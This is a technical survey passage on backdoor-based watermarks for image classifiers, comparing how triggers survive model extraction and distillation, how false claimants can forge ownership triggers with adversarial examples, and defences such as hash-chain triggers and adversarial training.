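Measurements of how well entangled watermarks pass to a copy differ widely. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* used ResNet-18 and trained the copy on the original's top labels for CIFAR-10 training images. It found a trigger accuracy of 65% or more for three kinds of trigger. *T2S* used the same kind of network, data and answers and found 0.6%, which rose to 15% when the original returned probabilities.

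The strength of the entanglement may explain part of this gap. The marked network's accuracy was more than five percentage points below an unmarked one's in the first experiment and less than one point below in the second. The trigger images may also matter. Jia and colleagues' usual triggers carry a visible mark, and if *T2S* used these, its low scores are more like the 8.5% for text triggers than the scores for noise or house numbers.

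Hu and colleagues also tested distillation, giving the thief the same 20% of the training images as for fine-tuning. The table shows the share of copies in which they detected each watermark.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logos | 10% | 20% | 55% |
| Abstract art | 20% | 65% | 50% |
| Entangled | 80% | 100% | 35% |
| MEA-Defender | 100% | 0% | not tested |
| Class-feature watermark | 100% | 100% | 100% |
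| TOPMark | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the schemes that tie triggers to the task did much better than out-of-distribution images. But MEA-Defender, which ranked first on CIFAR-10, ranked last on CIFAR-100, and abstract art did better than entanglement on Caltech-101. Hu and colleagues note that MEA-Defender had originally been tested against a different attack, in which the thief used the full dataset. The class-feature watermark was detectable in every copy, even though its triggers come from outside the task. TOPMark, which uses the lower probabilities in the model's output, was less reliable when the thief received only labels. In that setting, its detection rate on CIFAR-100 fell to 55%, but the copies' accuracy also fell, from 75.6% to 52.5%.

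DeepTracer, which makes each trigger by combining four photographs into one picture, did best in Yang and colleagues' comparison. Most of its success seems to come from these combined pictures, since 82.3% of the triggers worked in a copy even with the usual trigger loss alone. Adding the coupling loss, which draws triggers towards the target class, raised this to 94.6%, and selecting the triggers that survived a simulated theft raised it to 98.8%.

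Trigger accuracy still depends on the thief's choice of query images and architecture. In a separate series of tests on DeepTracer, copies trained on CIFAR-10 queries had a trigger accuracy of 83%, compared with more than 99% for CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet queries. Yang and colleagues suggest that more varied images make the composite features easier to learn. With CIFAR-10 queries and a different architecture, trigger accuracy ranged from 71% for the shallow AlexNet to 42% for the much deeper DenseNet-161. All these results exceed DeepTracer's 20% threshold.

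In a data-free attack, the attacker trains a generator to create the query images. DeepTracer had a trigger accuracy of 100% on a copy made by one such attack on CIFAR-10, but this result means less because the copy classified only 26% of ordinary images correctly. *T2S* ran the same type of attack with 20 million queries and obtained copies that were 85% to 89% accurate. Ordinary content triggers had a trigger accuracy of 85% on these copies, compared with about 1% with Knockoff. The generator is trained to produce images on which the copy and the original disagree, so some of its images may have been close enough to the triggers to reveal the watermark.

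### Rehearsing the theft with T2S

*T2S*, from June 2026, makes survival in a copy part of the training objective. The owner first trains a marked network with weights θ_T and an unmarked one with weights θ_S, which plays the part of the stolen copy. The two then take turns. In its turn, the simulated copy moves a small step towards the marked network's answers on ordinary training images:

$$\theta_S' = \theta_S - \lambda\,\nabla_{\theta_S} L_{KD}(\theta_T,\theta_S)$$

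Here L_KD is the difference between the two networks' output probabilities and λ is the step size. The owner next shows the triggers to the updated copy and calculates its loss L_WM on the target labels. The marked network then changes according to

$$\theta_T \leftarrow \theta_T - \mu\,\nabla_{\theta_T}\Big[L_{WM}(\theta_S') + \alpha\,L_{task}(\theta_T)\Big]$$

where μ is another step size and α sets the weight of the ordinary task. The copy's new weights depend on the marked network's answers, so the owner can work backwards through the copying step:

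$$\nabla_{\theta_T} L_{WM}(\theta_S') = -\lambda\,\frac{\partial^2 L_{KD}}{\partial\theta_T\,\partial\theta_S}\,\nabla_{\theta_S'}L_{WM}$$

The second derivative describes how a change in the marked network would have changed the copy's training step. The owner uses it to adjust the marked network's answers to ordinary images so that a network trained on those answers also moves towards the target labels for the triggers. The simulated copy never trains on the triggers.

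An earlier scheme, SSW, also simulates the theft, but it uses the result to adjust the trigger images. The adjusted triggers can also work on networks that were not stolen, so SSW needs additional unmarked networks to guard against false alarms. *T2S* keeps the triggers fixed and changes only the marked network.

The default trigger in *T2S* is a perturbation calculated to raise an unmarked network's confidence in the true class, whereas an ordinary adversarial perturbation lowers it. For CIFAR-10, the owner finds a single pattern that does this for trucks, adds it to 500 photographs and labels them "frog". *T2S* also tests images from outside the task and blends of two classes. The table shows trigger accuracy in CIFAR-10 copies trained on the original's probabilities.

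| Trigger | Without rehearsal | With rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution images | 52.3% | 94.5% |
| Blends of two classes | 31.3% | 99.7% |
| Calculated perturbation | 3.7% | 99.9% |

Without rehearsal, out-of-distribution triggers transferred best to the copied model, even though the thief queried the original only with task images. With rehearsal, results differed by about five percentage points depending on the trigger images used. The training method can therefore matter more than the kind of trigger, as it did for clean accuracy.

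With the default triggers, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.5%, compared with 90.1% without a watermark, and unmarked networks matched only 0.3% of the triggers. Copies trained only on the original's labels had a trigger accuracy of 97.6%, compared with 72.4% for the better version of SSW. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 68.7% and 34.8%. Extracting a second copy from the first did not remove the watermark.

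The owner rehearses with their own training images and architecture, and in most of the tests the thief had both. When only the query images changed, trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above 99% for three other datasets. Changing the architecture mattered more. A small vision transformer reached 80.5% trigger accuracy, though its clean accuracy was only 70.8%. Rehearsal also adds computation to training. One pass over CIFAR-10 took about seven minutes on a single graphics card with small batches, or just over two minutes with larger batches and 17.6 gigabytes of memory.

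Copies kept less of the watermark when they also learned from the true labels. *T2S* distilled its marked ResNet-18 networks into a smaller architecture, MobileNet-v2, using both the original's probabilities and the true labels of the training images. The copies' trigger accuracy averaged 73.9% on CIFAR-10 (standard deviation 18.9 points over five trials) and 80.7% on CIFAR-100. The change of architecture may account for part of the drop. But true labels also teach the copy the task without the watermark, so a thief with labelled data can rely less on the original's answers.

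## Can a trigger be mistaken for an ordinary adversarial example?

A trigger and an adversarial example can look the same to someone who sees only the image and the classifier's output. The difference is that the owner trains the classifier to give a particular output for a trigger, whereas an adversarial example exploits an error the classifier already makes.

Because triggers can resemble adversarial examples, an independently trained classifier may give an owner's triggers their assigned labels by chance. A false claimant may also perturb images until a classifier gives chosen labels, then present them as triggers. Training a network to resist adversarial examples may also lead it to correct the triggers' assigned labels as if they were errors.

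### Frontier stitching's coin-flip test

Frontier stitching trains a network to classify perturbed photographs correctly, so its ownership test has to allow for innocent networks that also get them right. Le Merrer and colleagues treat an unrelated network's answer to each trigger as a coin flip between the labels on either side of the nearby boundary. The number of errors Z on 100 triggers then behaves like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses:

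$$P(Z\le 41)=2^{-100}\sum_{z=0}^{41}\binom{100}{z}\approx 0.044$$

They describe 42 as the largest number of errors they tolerate, but their algorithm accepts a claim only if there are fewer than 42. The stricter rule is correct, because allowing a 42nd error would raise the probability to 0.067, above their 5% limit. With 20 triggers, the algorithm allows at most five errors, and the probability is about 0.02.

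Unmarked MNIST networks of three architectures were queried with triggers made for other networks to check for false alarms. Some passed the watermark test when the perturbation size was 0.025 or 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, but none passed at 0.5.

The true labels explain this result much better than the coin-flip assumption does. Most networks can still easily classify a digit with a perturbation of 0.025, so an innocent network gives the correct label and matches the trigger. A perturbation of 0.5 fools many other networks too, and each error counts as evidence of their innocence. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks therefore protects innocent networks in this test. If the triggers had wrong labels, transfer would make innocent networks more likely to match whenever the target label was the one that the perturbation tends to produce.

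The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the assumption that an innocent network classifies each trigger correctly half the time. If the true probability is 40%, the network passes about once in 10,000 tests. At 60% it passes 62% of the time, and at 70% more than 99% of the time. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues' 30 unmarked networks gave a threshold of 53.3%, below the 59% that the coin-flip test requires, so the test was strict enough for those networks. But it would probably give a false alarm for an unmarked network trained to resist perturbations, which could classify nearly all the triggers correctly. Using more triggers would not help, because the network would do well on those too.

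Fingerprints, which use adversarial examples without training the network on them, can also cause false alarms. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested several fingerprinting methods on networks that classify flowers or dog breeds. It compared each of four source networks with 36 models derived from the other three. IPGuard, which uses images near the decision boundary, wrongly identified 30.6% of these 144 pairs as copies. MetaV, which trains a separate network to judge the answers, did so for 4.8%.

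### Forging triggers for a model in hand

A false claimant can use an ambiguity attack to make counterfeit triggers for any model they have, without relying on a chance match. Lee and colleagues tested such attacks on copies they had made by model extraction from their 55 marked networks. They chose extraction to remove the owner's watermark first, so that the attacker could present the only working triggers. If the watermark stayed intact, both sides would have valid-looking claims. The attacker pretended to have used the "unrelated" scheme, for example by perturbing pictures of apples until a CIFAR-10 network labelled them "airplane".

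The forged triggers had a trigger accuracy of at least 94% on 48 of the 55 copies, and the perturbations were nearly invisible. On CIFAR-10, trigger accuracy was at least 97% for ten of the eleven schemes and 0% for the other, the passport scheme. Lee and colleagues count only 23 of the 55 attacks as successful, because they also require the forged triggers to score at least 20 percentage points higher than the owner's and the copy to keep most of its clean accuracy. The attack on unrelated triggers on CIFAR-10, for instance, doesn't count because the forged set scored 100% but the owner's still scored 95%.

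The owner's choice of trigger made little difference to how well the forgeries worked. That is unsurprising, because the attacker exploits the classifier's ordinary weakness to perturbations, so the same method should work on an unwatermarked network.

### Forging triggers for models that do not exist yet

An owner who commits to the triggers before releasing the model can defeat that attack, because the forger needs the model first. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a forger can get around this defense by making adversarial examples that are likely to fool any classifier for the task, committing to them with a timestamp, and waiting for someone else to release a model.

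The forger first trains a source model F₀ and n helper networks F₁ to Fₙ on similar data. To make a trigger with a chosen wrong label y, the forger then perturbs a photograph to minimise

$$L(F_0(\hat x),y)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(F_i(\hat x),y)$$

where x̂ is the perturbed photograph. If the scheme allows a different label for each image, the forger can push the photograph away from its true label and record whichever wrong label results. Liu and colleagues took 100 gradient steps and let each pixel change by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, which leaves the picture easy to recognise.

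Whether such a claim succeeds depends on the judge's threshold. Liu and colleagues consider three thresholds, based on honestly made triggers: the highest score of any innocent model, the lowest score of any real copy, and the average over innocent models and copies. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for an innocent model whose architecture and training images both differ from the forger's.

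| Scheme | Highest innocent score | Average threshold | Lowest copy score | Forged triggers on the innocent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract art | 10.0 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| Encoder | 23.0 | 61.5 | 100 | 94.3 |
| Entangled | 1.8 | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Adversarial fingerprint | 28.0 | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 |

The forged triggers exceed every threshold except the encoder's 100%. That threshold would also clear a thief whose copy no longer gave the assigned label to a single one of the triggers. Entangled watermarks are somewhat harder to forge because all the triggers must receive the same label, but even their forged triggers scored 100% when the forger and the innocent developer used the same architecture.

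The attack takes little compute. Making the triggers took about 14 minutes on one graphics card, and each of the ten helper networks took 18 minutes to train. The forger's own model could also be much less accurate than the innocent one. A source model with a clean accuracy of 75% was enough to exceed all the average thresholds against a model with 86.3%.

Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service whose architecture and training data they did not know. The task used photographs of faces and had only two labels. Rekognition gave the wrong label to about 68% of the forged triggers, above the strictest thresholds for abstract art (59%) and the encoder scheme (56%).

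These attacks assume that the forger has data similar to the innocent developer's. A model trained on rare or private data may therefore be safer, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

### Which kinds of trigger are easiest to forge?

Every scheme that only counts matching labels is open to forgery, because every ordinary classifier has adversarial examples. A judge can make forgery harder by also checking that the images are the kind of trigger the scheme uses, though how much this helps depends on what genuine triggers look like.

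If the owner's triggers are abstract art, a judge could reject perturbed photographs of cars. The forged triggers for this scheme appear to be perturbed task photographs, the same kind used for the encoder scheme and the fingerprint, so their score of 94.3% may overstate the danger when a judge accepts only abstract images. A forger could perturb abstract images instead, but it isn't clear how often other networks would give them the same labels.

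With logo triggers, the judge can similarly ask for the unmarked photographs and confirm that the logo is the only difference. With noise triggers, the judge can check that every image carries the same noise, so a forger would have to find one perturbation that works on many photographs. If the triggers must be unaltered training images, a forger can't perturb them but could still collect photographs that many classifiers get wrong.

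Such checks help least with adversarial-perturbation triggers, because a forger can perturb images just as an honest owner does, without training the model on them, and the finished images look the same. The encoder scheme has much the same problem unless the judge also examines the encoder, because its changes are faint and differ from image to image.

Frontier stitching and BlackMarks are even easier to forge because they use true labels. Liu and colleagues point out that a false claimant can submit images with their correct labels, and any accurate classifier will match them. In a genuine frontier-stitching set, the original model misclassifies half the images before it is watermarked, but the usual test doesn't include that model.

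A forger can even make images easier than ordinary photographs. Shao and colleagues reverse the fast gradient sign method:

$$\bar x=x-\gamma\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(F(x),y)\big)$$

The minus sign lowers the loss for the true label y, so separately trained networks tend to agree on the resulting image with high confidence. Such images were used against fingerprints that compare whole outputs. For ModelDiff on dog breeds, the average distance between the source network and independent ones fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 for real copies. The same images should also work for a false claim based on true-label triggers.

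Zhu and colleagues subtract a model's accuracy on a control set, made up of images that the marked network still gets wrong, from the model's score. This would stop the simplest version of the forgery. But a forger could fill the control set with perturbed images that fool most classifiers, so little would be subtracted and an innocent model would get a high score.

### Dated commitments and tests on independent models

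A dated commitment can support a forger's false ownership claim if the forger committed to transferable adversarial examples years earlier, because the innocent developer then has the later date.

Commitments also help only if developers make them, and Liu and colleagues knew of no timestamped model when they wrote. If a model has no timestamp, a forger can query it directly after release and tailor the images to it.

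Testing the triggers on independent models is a good defence against transferable forgeries. The judge trains several networks for the same task and rejects the triggers if the test would also identify those networks as stolen. A forger could copy the judge's networks through repeated disputes and make triggers that pass this check, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for them. The defence also depends on the timestamp, because images tailored to one released model may fail on the judge's networks, as genuine triggers do.

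### Who generates the triggers?

The judge could instead make sure that the claimant never had a chance to perturb the images. A cryptographic proof that the claimant followed the scheme's procedure can't ensure this for watermarks, because the procedure begins with the claimant choosing some images. A forger can choose adversarial ones at that point, and the rest of the proof would still be valid.

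A stronger measure is to have the judge generate the triggers. For abstract art, unrelated images, logos and noise, the judge can give the owner a set before training. For entangled watermarks and adversarial perturbations, the owner first has to submit a trained model, because the triggers depend on it. Either way, the judge has to generate triggers for every model, although few will ever be disputed. Fingerprints are more convenient because the judge can wait until a dispute begins, then generate them from a model the owner committed to earlier.

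The hash chain that Choi and colleagues use gives a similar benefit without a judge. From a secret key K, with a one-way hash function H and L triggers, the owner computes

$$B_L=H(K),\qquad B_{i-1}=H(B_i)$$

and uses each B as an image of random-looking pixels. Changing one pixel breaks the chain, so a forger can't adjust the images to suit a model. The owner can also disclose the chain in stages, starting with B₁, because nobody can work backwards from it to B₂. Adversarial-perturbation triggers cannot come from a hash in this way, because their pixels have to follow a network's gradient.

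The target labels are the digits of the owner's digital signature, written in base ten for ten classes. A 256-bit signature gives 78 labels. Taking the labels from a signature stops a forger from choosing each one freely, but a low threshold would still be risky on a network that puts nearly all random images in one class, because the number of matches then depends on how often that class appears in the signature. The estimate of two in a trillion for 14 matches out of 100 assumes that each class appears ten times, but a given class appears at least 14 times in about one in eight random signatures of that length.

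A forger might also be able to try many signatures. Choi and colleagues give a hash of the owner's name as an example of a signature, and a company can spell its name in many ways. The forger would need about 76,000 attempts on average to find a signature in which the favoured class appears at least 25 times, which is easy for a computer. Finding one in which it appears 70 or more times is practically impossible, so the chain protects well if the threshold is high. However, its random-looking images are among the easiest for a thief to filter out.

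Shao and colleagues apply a related idea to fingerprints. The owner registers a small picture, such as a logo of 16 × 16 black and white squares, and perturbs images until the network's responses to them encode the picture's 256 bits. In one version, an image counts as 1 if the network's outputs before and after the perturbation are very similar, and as −1 otherwise. The test allows at most 80 wrong bits. If each bit were a fair coin toss, a network would pass by chance about once in a billion tests.

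The method identified all 48 derived models and raised no false alarms in 144 comparisons with independent models. Including independent models in the search did little to help forgers make the logo appear on other networks. These results are encouraging, but the one-in-a-billion figure applies to random images, and a forger doesn't choose images at random. Liu and colleagues also forced a chosen label on 69% or more of their CIFAR-10 triggers, so fixing the target in advance is not always enough. The longer and more arbitrary signature may explain the difference.

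### Can the claimant produce an unmarked model?

Lee and colleagues propose asking both sides for a working model without any watermark. The owner has the network from before the triggers were added, while the thief has only the marked one. The researchers argue that a thief who could remove the watermark would have done so before offering the service, so there would be no dispute.

This works best for schemes that add triggers to a finished network, such as frontier stitching. An owner who includes the triggers from the start of training, as Adi and colleagues and Choi and colleagues do, has no unmarked version and would have to train a second network to get one. The thief may also have an unmarked version. Model extraction removed most kinds of trigger in Lee and colleagues' tests, so they recommend studying attackers who remove the owner's watermark before claiming the resulting model.

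The request also does not expose the kind of false claimant that Liu and colleagues describe. That person has a real model of their own and could probably fine-tune a second version to classify the forged triggers correctly, so both sides would have a working model to present.

### What adversarial training does to triggers

Adversarial training teaches a network the correct labels of perturbed images, which makes it harder to fool. A thief can use it to try to overwrite a watermark. Le Merrer and colleagues tested this on MNIST by perturbing 1,000 new digits and fine-tuning their marked networks on them. Each trigger set contained 100 images.

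| Network | Triggers lost | Claims that still succeeded | Clean accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 17.8 | 100% | 98.3% |
| Fully connected | 27.7 | 100% | 97.2% |
| Recurrent | 37.4 | 88.4% | 98.9% |

The watermark mostly survived, but the recurrent network came close to the limit of 41 errors. Its accuracy was still high, so a thief could plausibly have trained it for longer. True labels probably help frontier stitching, since adversarial training also teaches the correct labels of perturbed digits. Adversarial training would work directly against ROWBACK, which labels a perturbed car "frog", because the thief would be training the network to label perturbed cars "automobile".

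The owner may also want a watermarked network to resist adversarial examples. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained networks with both properties, repeating each combination ten times. They replaced the ordinary training images with perturbed ones and added 100 triggers from another dataset, such as traffic signs for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is the share of perturbed test images that a network classifies correctly.

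| Dataset | Trigger accuracy | Robust accuracy without triggers | Robust accuracy with triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 95% | 88% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99% | 69% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97% | 82% | 65% |

Adversarial training did not erase these out-of-distribution triggers, but the network's resistance to adversarial examples fell. The drop surprised Szyller and Asokan because they had chosen triggers far from the task data. They suggest that the network stores the triggers close to the task data, and that the random labels make it easier to find a perturbation that causes an error.

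The effect may not usually be this large. In their experiments, the watermark alone lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 82%, whereas others measured a loss of half a percentage point or less with abstract-art triggers. A gentler way of embedding the triggers might also reduce robustness less. But when they left the triggers out of the adversarial part of training, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 65% to 69%, and trigger accuracy fell from 97% to 90%.

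The results were very different for marks that resemble adversarial perturbations. Szyller and Asokan also tested "radioactive data", in which the owner adds faint, calculated perturbations to 10% of the training images and keeps their true labels. A network trained on these images should have a lower loss on the perturbed versions than on the originals, and the owner measures that difference. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the difference from 0.202 to 0.003, too small to show that the network had learned from the marked images. Robust accuracy stayed at 81%. Adversarial training adds a calculated perturbation to every training image, so the owner's perturbations no longer stand out.

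Radioactive data has no wrong target labels, so this is only indirect evidence about adversarial-perturbation triggers. It suggests that the more a mark resembles what adversarial training corrects, the less likely it is to survive. *Elevating Defenses* (2023) proposes using adversarial training to generate the triggers too, so that they resemble the perturbed images already in the training set. This is meant to stop the watermark from interfering with robustness, but it would also make genuine triggers harder to tell from forged ones.

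An innocent developer can use adversarial training to protect against false claims. In a test by Liu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, it lowered the score of forged triggers from 94.3% to 32.5%, and clean accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. The forged triggers' score was still above the average threshold of 29% for abstract art, so a judge who used that threshold would accept the false claim. Adversarial training also took 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, and a forger can respond with larger perturbations. If the claimant uses frontier stitching, adversarial training could make a false claim more likely to succeed, because correct classification of perturbed photographs counts as evidence of the watermark in that test.
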